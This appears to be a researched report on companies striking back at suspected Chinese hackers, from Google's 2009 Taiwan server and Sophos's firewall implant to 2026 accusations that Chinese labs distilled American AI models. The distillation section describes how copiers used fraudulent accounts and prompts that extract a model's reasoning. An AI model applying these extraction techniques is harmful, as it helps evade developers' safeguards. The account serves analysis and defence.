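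After Google's move to Hong Kong, both governments played the matter down. Qin called it "mainly an individual commercial case." At the same briefing, RFE/RL reported, he announced high-level talks with Clinton and the US Treasury secretary for late May. The White House, under pressure from Congress over China's currency, also tried to minimize the move's importance. Hu attended Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington in April.

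By acting as a private company, Google may have kept the quarrel from becoming a dispute between governments. Because a company had made the accusation, Chinese officials could call the affair a commercial dispute, as they did from January to March. If Obama had accused China of the intrusion himself, the foreign ministry could hardly have left the response to the industry ministry. The timing of China's harsher language also supports this interpretation, since the foreign ministry's sharpest statement followed Clinton's speech rather than Google's post.

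On the opposite reading, Google drew the two governments into the dispute. Clinton demanded an explanation from Beijing the night Google made its announcement, and Chinese newspapers were treating Google as an arm of the White House even before her speech on internet freedom. A company with weaker ties to the US government might have looked more like a private business with a complaint. One contact warned the US embassy that Google's announcement could become more dangerous to US-China relations than Taiwan or Tibet.

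The second reading describes January better, and the first describes the situation by the end of March. Google started a public argument between two governments that had avoided one for years. The argument stayed small because both governments wanted other things from each other that year and found it convenient to call the dispute commercial. Calling it commercial would have done little to contain it if either government had wanted a confrontation. The comparison with arms sales to Taiwan doesn't cleanly show whether China reacts differently to private and official action, because China regards those sales as a threat to its territory and would probably have objected more strongly to them whoever was responsible.

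Foreign companies in China did not assume the matter was over. A consultant in Beijing reminded the embassy that Intel had threatened to withdraw in 2003 over Chinese demands to modify its encryption-enabled products. The Chinese government backed down, but the consultant believed it was still punishing the industry seven years later. People's Daily continued to attack Google in March 2011 with an article called "From the East India Company to Google," translated by the China Media Project. The article accused the company of helping to stir up that year's revolts in the Middle East.

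### Whether the intrusions stopped

The command-and-control servers used in Operation Aurora went offline on January 4, 2010, eight days before Google's announcement, so the public accusation cannot have been the reason. The intruders may have noticed that Google had cut them off, or that someone had been inside the machine in Taiwan, but nobody outside the operation knows who shut the servers down.

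The attacks paused only briefly, if at all. Dark Reading reported in February 2010 that they were still under way, and in 2012 Symantec linked the same group to later break-ins at defense suppliers and many other companies. In June 2011 Google disclosed a phishing campaign that appeared to come from Jinan, the Chinese city that is home to one of the two schools in the Aurora investigation. It targeted the Gmail accounts of hundreds of people, including senior American officials, Chinese activists and journalists. China's foreign ministry again denied any involvement. Phishing for individual passwords is much simpler than breaking into Google's network, and different hackers may have been responsible. But people apparently working from China were still trying to get into activists' e-mail a year and a half after Google disclosed the Aurora attack.

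## Later pursuits of Chinese hackers by Sophos and Google

Google has never acknowledged entering the server in Taiwan. Sophos, a British security firm, was more open about its own pursuit of Chinese hackers, disclosing in October 2024 that it had put hidden software on machines it believed they were using. Google has since made disrupting hackers an official part of its work and says it will act legally. Both companies worked mainly on their own products and services, which put them in a stronger legal position than Google had in 2009. China responded to both cases with its usual denials and complaints of slander.

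### How Sophos found the developers

Sophos makes firewalls, devices that filter the traffic between an organization's network and the internet. In Sophos' *Hunter versus spy* (2024), the company's security chief, Ross McKerchar, explained that firewalls attract state hackers because the devices are "powerful, always on, and have constant connectivity." An intruder who controls one can enter the network behind it or use it to disguise attacks on others.

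In April 2020, attackers broke into Sophos firewalls around the world through a flaw unknown to the company. According to Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* (2024), the company sent out a fix that installed itself on most of the devices and made them send back more technical data (telemetry). Analysts searched the data for the earliest trace of the attack and found a firewall in Chengdu, in China's Sichuan province, on which somebody had been testing the technique since February.

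Registration records for trial licences then led Sophos to other firewalls under the name "gbigmao," whose users typed commands typical of people looking for flaws. Sophos concluded with medium confidence that the Chengdu device belonged to a research institute run by Sichuan Silence, a local security company. Up to this point Sophos had relied on its own records, much as Google did when it followed its stolen data to Taiwan.

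Sophos went to the authorities about the attackers' command-and-control server, which was in the Netherlands. It contacted the Dutch cybersecurity agency, which passed the request to the police. Within two days the police had obtained a warrant and taken the server offline to examine it. Going to the authorities is roughly what the US Justice Department advises hacked companies to do, and in this case it was much faster than critics of that route might expect. But the Netherlands has an experienced computer crime unit and no reason to protect the attackers, and other victims cannot count on the server being in such a country.

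A company that registers domain names also gave Sophos the domains that the malware used. Sophos sinkholed them, meaning it redirected the attackers' traffic to its own computer. The attackers lost contact with the infected firewalls, and Sophos could see which devices were still trying to connect.

The hackers adapted quickly. In a second wave that June, they installed a small program that waited for instructions instead of contacting a server, so Sophos had no domain to take over. The instructions came from about 175 addresses in a network that hid the original source.

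### What Sophos placed on the attackers' firewalls

During the April attack, Sophos had started building another tool, an implant that ran in the kernel (the core of a firewall's operating system) and could send files and activity logs to Sophos without the user noticing. The company intended to use it only when it had "high confidence" that a device was in the hands of people developing attacks.

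After consulting its lawyers, Sophos first used the implant on July 9, 2020, on a gbigmao firewall. Analysts watched the user write and run a simple script. The script was of little interest, but the test showed that the analysts could follow the attackers' work almost as it happened.

On July 27 they put the implant on a group of gbigmao firewalls and soon saw somebody testing a previously unknown way to take full control of a Sophos device. They copied the details and reproduced the attack. A search the next day showed the attack had already hit two customers, a law firm and an IT services company. Sophos released a patch on July 30. It knew the attackers read its help pages about patches, so it bundled this one with fixes for several minor problems to hide its purpose.

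When Google looked at the Taiwan server, it reportedly found only the aftermath of attacks. Sophos could see some attacks while they were being prepared, so it could protect customers who had not yet been hit. Sophos therefore had a much better practical argument for looking at an attacker's machine than Google did.

Sophos also collected files, including malware for Apple computers and phones, from firewalls registered to a second user, "TStark." Soon afterward, Sophos and the security firm Volexity found signs of the same tools on a device at an organization that supports Tibetan exiles. In 2022 Sophos saw a user of another monitored firewall testing a bootkit, a program that hides in the firmware and loads before the operating system. The company prepared defenses against it and has not reported finding it on any victim's device.

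The monitoring did not catch everything. In March 2022 an outside researcher told Sophos about a serious flaw, for which the company paid $20,000. Sophos then discovered that attackers were already using the flaw. Sophos also acknowledged in its overview of the case that the attackers found out their test devices were reporting to the company and blocked the reports.

McKerchar thinks the operation greatly reduced the harm to customers. Early attacks affected tens of thousands of them, whereas Sophos could limit or prevent some later ones. The July 2020 discovery supports his view, but the fall in the number of customers affected is weaker evidence, because the attackers had by then moved from mass attacks to a few chosen targets, such as government agencies. Sophos may have pushed them to make that change, or the attackers may have wanted different victims.

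### The licence agreement and the agencies

In *Sophos's Five-Year-Long Cyber Knife Fight With Chinese APTs*, Uren (2024) reports McKerchar as saying that the licence agreement that comes with the firewalls was "certainly part of" how Sophos's lawyers came to approve the implant. McKerchar did not go into details.

The argument is presumably that anyone who uses a Sophos firewall has agreed to let the company install software on it and collect data from it. If so, the access was authorized and the CFAA did not forbid it. Google is not known to have had such an agreement in 2009.

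The argument is plausible but has weak points. A customer who lets a manufacturer repair a firewall has not obviously agreed to let it copy files in secret, so much depends on the wording of the licence. Someone must also have accepted the terms, and Sophos believed that some of the physical firewalls in one of the attackers' test labs had been resold secondhand. A licence written by a British company also cannot settle what Chinese law allows on a machine in Chengdu.

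In his essay *From the frontlines*, McKerchar wrote that privacy was "front-and-center" in Sophos's thinking and that the technical data it needed did not include personal information. This argument is fair for the telemetry Sophos gathered from all its customers, but less convincing for an implant that could retrieve files, because Sophos could not know what a file contained before copying it.

Sophos also risked choosing the wrong person. Honest researchers take firewalls apart and test attacks on them too, and Sophos pays them for what they find. The company suspected that a community of researchers in Chengdu was reporting flaws to manufacturers while sharing them with contractors who hacked for the Chinese state. Telling an attacker from a researcher must have been difficult, and outsiders have only Sophos's word that it did so correctly.

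Sophos thanked many agencies for their help, including the FBI and the NSA in the United States and the national cybersecurity agencies of Britain, France and the Netherlands. McKerchar said the company was "working with law enforcement at the time" and that the NSA and its British counterpart for cybersecurity had been "incredibly supportive." These statements do not establish that any of the agencies approved the implant beforehand. In its timeline of events before the implant's first use, Sophos mentions only the lawyers.

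### The American charges and China's answer

On December 10, 2024, about six weeks after Sophos published its account, American prosecutors unsealed charges against Guan Tianfeng, an employee of Sichuan Silence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Hacker Charged for Conspiring to Develop and Deploy Malware* alleges that Guan and others infected about 81,000 firewalls in the April 2020 attack. When Sophos began removing the malware, the hackers allegedly changed it to encrypt the files of victims who tried to remove it, but this failed. McKerchar told SecurityWeek that Guan was the person Sophos had known as gbigmao.

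The Treasury imposed sanctions on Guan and Sichuan Silence the same day, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information. The Justice Department described the company as a private firm that had worked for China's Ministry of Public Security, while Axios' *U.S. sanctions, charges Chinese hacker for infecting firewalls* (2024) called it a government contractor whose main clients were intelligence agencies. Working for the state does not prove that the state ordered this attack, and the charges remain allegations.

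American officials praised Sophos, and an FBI agent said the company's efforts and the bureau's had formed "a powerful partnership." The implant was public by then, but it evidently did not deter them from associating with the company. But the case is poor evidence that Sophos needed the implant to identify anyone. The charges concern the April attack, which Sophos had traced to gbigmao through telemetry and registration records more than two months before it first used the implant.

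China responded the next day. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 11, 2024* (2024), Mao rejected "unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction" against Chinese companies and citizens, and urged Washington to stop using cybersecurity to smear China. The state-run Global Times reported her remarks in *Chinese FM slams US' sanctions on Chinese firm over so-called firewall compromise* (2024), a headline that cast doubt on the attack.

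Mao criticized only the US government and did not mention Sophos or its implant. China could have used Sophos's own published statements to accuse a British company of spying on Chinese citizens. The omission is only weak evidence that Beijing did not mind the implant, because the reporter had asked about the reward and the sanctions. Beijing may also have found it awkward to complain about surveillance of devices whose users were accused of attacking 81,000 other devices.

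### Google's disruption unit

In August 2025 Sandra Joyce, a vice president of Google's threat intelligence group, announced at a conference that the company was setting up a "disruption unit." According to CyberScoop's *Google previews cyber ‘disruption unit’*, she said it would look for chances to take down hacking campaigns through "legal and ethical disruption," and asked other companies to join in.

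Google had already used the courts against botnets, networks of hijacked devices, in two operations, in 2021 and July 2025, according to *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife* (Uren, 2025). Microsoft had been getting such court orders since 2010. In a court-approved takedown, a judge authorizes the company to seize or disable the domains the hackers use, so the company does not have to rely on its own reading of the law.

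In January 2026, the unit targeted IPIDEA in what appears to have been one of its first operations. IPIDEA let customers send their traffic through other people's phones and home computers, usually without the owners' knowledge. *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google had seen more than 550 hacking groups use the service in one week, some of them linked to China. Google obtained court orders against the domains that ran and advertised the network, and gave its technical analysis to law enforcement and other companies.

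Google formally launched the unit that March. Joyce said it was not a "hacking back" initiative and would use intelligence to protect "our own platforms," according to Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* (2026). Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, which had helped investigate Operation Aurora and now belongs to Google, said the work was "not just about disabling things within the Google ecosystem," because Google wanted partners who could act elsewhere. The two statements are compatible if each partner acts only on its own systems or with a court's permission, but this means that Google could still help disrupt hackers outside its own platforms.

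### The action against UNC2814

In February 2026, shortly before the formal launch, Google acted against a suspected Chinese espionage group that it calls UNC2814 and had tracked since 2017. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes 53 confirmed intrusions in 42 countries, mostly at telecommunications companies and government bodies. It is less precise about suspected intrusions, giving at least 20 further countries in one passage and a combined total of more than 70 countries in another.

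Mandiant had found the group's malware, GRIDTIDE, on a customer's server. GRIDTIDE received commands through a Google spreadsheet. It checked the first cell about once a second for a command, carried out any that it found and wrote the result back into the sheet. It transferred files through the cells below in 45-kilobyte pieces. If the first cell stayed empty for long enough, the malware checked only every five to ten minutes, probably to attract less attention. To a network administrator, this looked like an employee using an ordinary office program.

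On one infected machine, the group had access to names, phone numbers, and voter and national identity numbers. Google thought the group wanted such data to track particular people, and noted that Chinese hackers had used similar access to watch dissidents and activists. Google did not directly see the group remove sensitive data in this campaign. The post describes the malware in great detail but gives little evidence of a Chinese connection beyond the choice of targets, which may be why Google kept the word "suspected."

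Google terminated the cloud projects that the group controlled and disabled its accounts, which cut off its access to the spreadsheets. With unnamed partners, Google sinkholed the group's current and former domains and disabled all the other infrastructure it knew of. It notified the victims and published technical details so that others could search their own networks. Google expected the group to try hard to rebuild, but thought this would not be easy because an operation of this size usually takes years to build.

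Google's right to close accounts on its own service is hardly in doubt. But the group also used servers at outside hosting companies, and Google does not explain whether those companies shut the servers down voluntarily, a court ordered it, or somebody used another method. The companies most likely cooperated, since they generally don't want such customers and Google had publicly committed itself to legal means.

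*Google disrupts Chinese-linked hackers that attacked 53 groups globally*, a Reuters report published by KSL, includes a reply from Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy. Liu said that countries should address cybersecurity through dialogue, that China fought hacking under its laws, and that it rejected attempts to use the subject "to smear or slander China." In the reply, Liu did not dispute any particular finding or object to what Google had done to the accounts.

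The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026), from the day after the announcement, includes no question about the matter. In June 2023, the ministry had called a report by Mandiant, a US security firm, "far-fetched and unprofessional." Fortune's *China calls Google's hacking claims 'far-fetched and unprofessional'* (2023) attributes the report's claims to Google in its headline. The embassy's reply in 2026 was milder, even though Google had shut down an operation that time and the 2023 report only described hacking. This contrast should not carry much weight, because an embassy and a ministry may have different habits.

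Singapore's telecommunications regulator, IMDA, passed Google's findings to the industry in an advisory, *UNC2814 “GRIDTIDE” Cyber-Espionage Campaign Against Global Telecoms* (2026).

### How the two cases compare with the Taiwan server

| | Taiwan server, 2009 | Sophos, from 2020 | UNC2814, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machine | Unknown owner, possibly a bystander | Firewalls made by Sophos and used by suspected attackers | Google's own cloud, plus outside domains and servers |
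| By what right | None known | Licence agreement, in part | Control of its own service; unexplained for the rest |
| Who knew beforehand | Reportedly no government | Company lawyers; police were already involved in the wider case | Unnamed partners |
| What China did | Made no known public comment on the server | Rejected US sanctions; did not mention the implant | Issued a general denial through its embassy |

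In 2009 Google reportedly only read what was on the Taiwan server, whereas in 2026 it destroyed much of UNC2814's operation. The 2026 action is nevertheless easier to defend, because legality under American law depends first on who controls the machine and only then on what was done there. UNC2814 had put its command channel on Google's own computers, so Google could close it without entering anyone else's. A victim cannot do this when the intruders rent a server from a third party, as the Aurora hackers may have done.

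Sophos falls in between. It made the firewalls, but other people owned and used them, and its implant was closer to spying than anything Google is known to have done to UNC2814. Unlike Google in 2009, though, Sophos had good reason to think the users were the attackers themselves. The owner of a hijacked server may have no part in the attack, but someone who uses a firewall for months to develop attacks is probably an attacker, though possibly an honest researcher.

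Sophos was also in touch with police before it used the implant, while Google reportedly entered the Taiwan server first and told the government afterward. This difference matters less if Sophos did not ask any agency about the implant. Google may well have told governments before it acted against UNC2814, given how many government networks the group had entered, but it did not say so.

China's response varied least. It denied wrongdoing and complained of smears, but is not publicly known to have retaliated against either company over these actions. One reason may be that it had blocked most of Google's services by 2014 and had little left to take from the company.

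### Whether such steps lead to private hacking

Some observers see Google's unit as a move toward private hacking with government approval. Uren, who welcomed the prospect, called the unit "a sensible incremental step". Joyce had chosen to announce it at a conference about hacking back, and Uren suspected that Google wanted to do something bolder than carry out more court-ordered takedowns. He suggested that Google could rewrite its terms of service to give itself more freedom to act, much as Sophos had relied on its licence.

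Others at the conference discussed going much further. Some in Congress wanted the president to give companies letters of marque to hack foreign criminals. Governments once issued these commissions to let private ships attack enemy vessels. John Keefe, a former National Security Council official, told the audience that the government had considered a narrow version aimed at ransomware gangs, with rules for participating companies. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had studied the Aurora attacks at McAfee, dismissed the fear of escalation, arguing that foreign hackers were already attacking American hospitals and utilities and so had little left to threaten.

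None of the three cases tests his claim properly. China did not visibly escalate, but nobody had damaged a computer in China either.

Uren answers the worry about a slippery slope by distinguishing a company's defense of its own products from letters of marque. Letters of marque could let private hackers go after a wide range of targets, whereas a company defending its own products is limited to the people who attack them. He called this "reassuringly tightly scoped." The distinction works well for Google's cloud accounts, because Google can remove attackers from its own servers without claiming a right to search their computers.

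Limiting a company to its own products works less well for products it has sold. Sophos makes a specialized device, but Google's products include the Chrome browser and the Android system, which run on an enormous number of phones and computers. If terms of service can authorize hidden software on a suspect's device, this limit would still let Google reach a large share of the world's suspects. Google would also choose those suspects itself, without the judge who reviews a takedown. McKerchar said he had disclosed the implant partly to encourage other manufacturers to consider similar action, so this is a realistic prospect, though Google has not announced any such plan.

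Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a study of civil takedowns for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, would rather improve the court process. Seymour told Uren that hacking back and letters of marque were "a distraction." Court-ordered takedowns work but can take months, while criminals move in seconds, so Seymour's study proposed a specialized court to speed them up. This would keep a judge involved, but it would do little about a server whose host ignores American court orders.

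The White House has moved toward allowing private cyber operations since Google launched its unit. In March 2026 the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not want companies hacking on the government's behalf, according to Washington Technology. Five months later President Trump signed the memorandum on private operations against foreign criminal groups. Nothing public suggests that Google's unit caused the change. The memorandum also rests on a different principle, since a company's permission would come from the government rather than from its control of a product. It does not cover espionage by a foreign state, which Google suspected in both 2009 and 2026.

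## The 2026 accusations that Chinese firms copied American AI models

In 2026 American AI labs, and then the US government, accused several Chinese firms of copying American models by sending them millions of questions and training on the answers. The copying went through the labs' own services, so the labs could investigate it using their own records. Nobody has reported that a lab entered an accused firm's computers. The government supported the labs more firmly than it had supported Google in 2010, by making the accusation itself and naming the firms.

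### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means putting many questions to a capable "teacher" model and training a "student" model to give similar answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the method cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the copier still needs advanced chips. Unlike a thief who has the model's weights, a copier who distills has to keep sending questions to the model, and its developer can record them.

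Copiers therefore try to hide their identities. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. The company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that get around this restriction with networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' questions with ordinary customers' requests. Lawfare reported that resellers charge Chinese users as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price and also sell logs of their conversations to Chinese model makers. A firm that buys these logs can train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself, so Anthropic's records would not identify it.

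A request to act as an expert data analyst may look harmless on its own, but Anthropic said it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Copiers especially want a model's reasoning, the step-by-step working it produces before answering, and Anthropic tries to keep them from collecting it. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

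### The labs' evidence

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been drawing attention to such copying since early 2025. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Mahmood cited a memo that OpenAI had sent the committee in February 2026.

Anthropic made its own accusations on February 23. It wrote that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

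Anthropic identified the firms from IP addresses and technical data attached to the requests. It traced this data to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

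This is stronger evidence of who was responsible than Google is known to have found in 2010, when the attacks were traced to a server that anyone might have hijacked. But Anthropic did not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check the match. It also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these firms and supports limits on chip exports to China. In the same post, it argued that the copying strengthened the case for those limits.

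On June 10 Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models. The letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Euronext. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July, the largest such campaign the company had measured. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. These totals are far higher than February's, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

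Anthropic also wrote that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. In one request, a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked whether a person under camera surveillance in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek allegedly passed requests to Claude too, including some that exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

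Google reportedly had to enter a server in Taiwan to learn about other victims. Anthropic received Chinese and Russian secrets on its own service, which put it in a much safer legal position, though it was examining the conversations of people who did not know they were using Claude.

Anthropic wrote that Alibaba had used Claude's answers to train three versions of Qwen. A lab's records show what a firm asked but not necessarily what it did with the answers. Anthropic may have known because Alibaba was also using Claude to help build its systems for developing models.

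### Washington names the firms

In an April 23 memo quoted by WYSU (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He said the administration would share intelligence with American AI companies and help them develop defenses, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department sent a cable telling diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and TechRadar says the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs.

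Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as Reuters (2026) reported. Fable was Anthropic's most advanced publicly available model. The accusation mattered more because K3 could spread freely. *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes K3 as the world's largest model with openly available weights.

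The published evidence for that accusation is mixed. US agencies later listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled for Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. But in its own September account of Moonshot, Anthropic mentions only Opus, a different line of Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged one distillation case involving Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, and Kratsios may have been referring to that case.

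The government's most detailed accusation came on September 8, in an advisory that the NSA published with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US cyber defense agency. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes separate allegations against each company, including that Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

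The agencies wrote that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." They claimed only that the government probably knew about the practice, not that it had ordered it. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published, supports this caution, finding that Beijing encouraged distillation but did not instruct companies to distill American models.

The agencies probably relied partly on the labs' own records, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's accusations. But it also covered Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, and the agencies have intelligence sources that no lab has.

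In 2010 the US government had not publicly vouched for Google's claims, and the official who linked the attack to the Chinese government did so anonymously. In 2026 a presidential adviser accused a Chinese company under his own name, and three agencies then published a list of firms. This may be partly because accusing companies of copying a product is less serious than accusing the Chinese state of spying. As in 2010, officials could cite a company's findings without revealing their own sources. Anthropic had no Chinese sales of Claude to protect, which made it easier to ask for help publicly.

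### The replies from Beijing and the firms

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander," according to PC Gamer. After Kratsios's statement about Moonshot, China's commerce ministry gave a fuller reply, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington imposed sanctions.

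CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the ministry denied the copying while defending distillation as a widespread practice. Both positions could be true, but defending distillation makes the denial less convincing. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones to depend on copying. That argument is weak if MiniMax really switched to a new Claude model within a day.

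The foreign ministry responded to the advisory on September 9. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and that the ministry urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears." AFP's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026) adds that Beijing complained of double standards. This was similar to what Chinese officials told Google in 2010.

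The accused firms said almost nothing. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February post when TechInformed covered it. AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because any company facing possible sanctions has reason to say little.

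Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the copying could be intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting against actual theft, though it made no concrete commitments.

The advisory came shortly before a White House meeting planned for late September between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) suggested that the advisory could complicate relations. But in mid-November, AsiaOne reported that the two presidents were expected to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, so the dispute had evidently not stopped leaders' meetings. The dispute still caused friction, and two days before the summit Washington announced new restrictions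 on China's access to advanced chips.

### Theft or breach of contract

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Some Chinese researchers have written openly about the practice, which suggests they don't consider it theft. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and using them to build training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

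OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, so a copier may only have broken a contract. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out that existing export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation either. American labs are also in an awkward position to sue because, as CyberScoop noted, artists, authors and media organizations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission.

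These arguments fit the Shanghai paper better than the campaigns Anthropic described. Anthropic alleges that the account networks used stolen credit cards and access keys, which would be a crime whatever the copiers did with the answers. Using a stolen key is closer to using a stolen password than to ignoring terms of service, so the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be easier to apply. But the resellers may have done the stealing, and a prosecutor would need to connect the Chinese labs to it. "Theft" may therefore be a fair word for how some copiers got access, but it is much more debatable for distillation itself.

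### How the labs fought back

The labs' known countermeasures have been limited to their own services or have relied on cooperation with others. Anthropic banned accounts, tightened identity checks and shared technical signs of copying with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on October 12, 2026, Anthropic estimated that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers collected by about 90 to 99 percent.

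*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's defenses against copying. Anthropic limited users' ability to edit a conversation's history, which can be used to extract a model's reasoning. It also built a detection system that it said wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, reduced suspects' quotas, and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. Anthropic admitted that these measures cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers, and warned that copiers would move to less protected services if other companies did not adopt similar defenses.

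In their advisory, the three agencies went further and suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers without telling them. This is probably the closest any of the proposals comes to retaliation. A lab could damage a rival's model without entering the rival's network, because the rival would train on the bad answers. The Next Web objected that a customer under false suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

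Labs had little reason to break into a Chinese firm's computers. They could use their own records to identify and block many copiers, and the government was already making their case.

The government had done less to punish the copying. According to Zhou, by mid-October it had not responded to the accusations by adding any Chinese model company to the Entity List of foreign firms subject to export restrictions. A proposed Senate defense bill would have barred the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or models derived from theirs. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 targeted computing power instead. It required licenses for Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centers.

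Some evidence from the Chinese side suggests that the labs' defenses worked. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on November 26, citing a single unnamed person, that Z.AI had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The same person said that the new computing rule could push the release into 2027, which would make it harder to tell how much of the delay the labs caused.

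## If an AI lab pursued stolen model weights abroad

Suppose an American frontier AI lab discovers that intruders have copied its best model's weights from its network to a server in another country. A local hosting company owns the server and rents it to a customer the lab has never heard of. The intruders' methods lead the lab to suspect a hacking group that works for the Chinese state. The reactions described below are inferences from what happened to Google and other companies.

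Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and no theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public since. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because most Aurora victims never came forward and a lab would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

The nearest reported case is a smaller one at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) describes two breaches there in October 2026. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts and reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a few of them. Fireworks linked that breach to a criminal group, hired a security firm and notified law enforcement. There is no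 report that it pursued the intruders itself.

Much more has been written about preventing such a theft than about responding to one. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, is about protecting weights from thieves. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) do consider the response in *AI Security Priorities*. They find that the US government has made no clear commitment to protect weights held by private companies and has not indicated what it would do to a thief. They want it to adopt a deterrence strategy that includes sanctions and diplomatic consequences. The experts they consulted rated this the most important of the priorities considered.

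### How long it takes to copy a model

If the model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and the lab stores each in one byte, the weights take up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them over a link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours.

| Speed of the link | Time to copy one terabyte |
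|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days 6 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |

Google disclosed the Aurora intrusion about four weeks after detecting it. In that time, a one-gigabit link could copy a terabyte of weights about 300 times. Google reportedly got into the Taiwan server earlier than that, but even if a lab entered the server three days after the theft, the thief would have had time to make more than 30 copies over that link. The thief needs only one copy that the lab doesn't know about, and it would fit on a portable drive.

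The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security gave a similar warning in 2016. It used the term "rescue missions" for hacking into a thief's network to learn how far stolen information has spread and ultimately recover it. Such missions are "rarely successful," it wrote, because an advanced thief will probably hide copies of the data or back it up offline as soon as it arrives. The center advised against them even when the government takes part, although it otherwise wanted companies to have more freedom to defend themselves.

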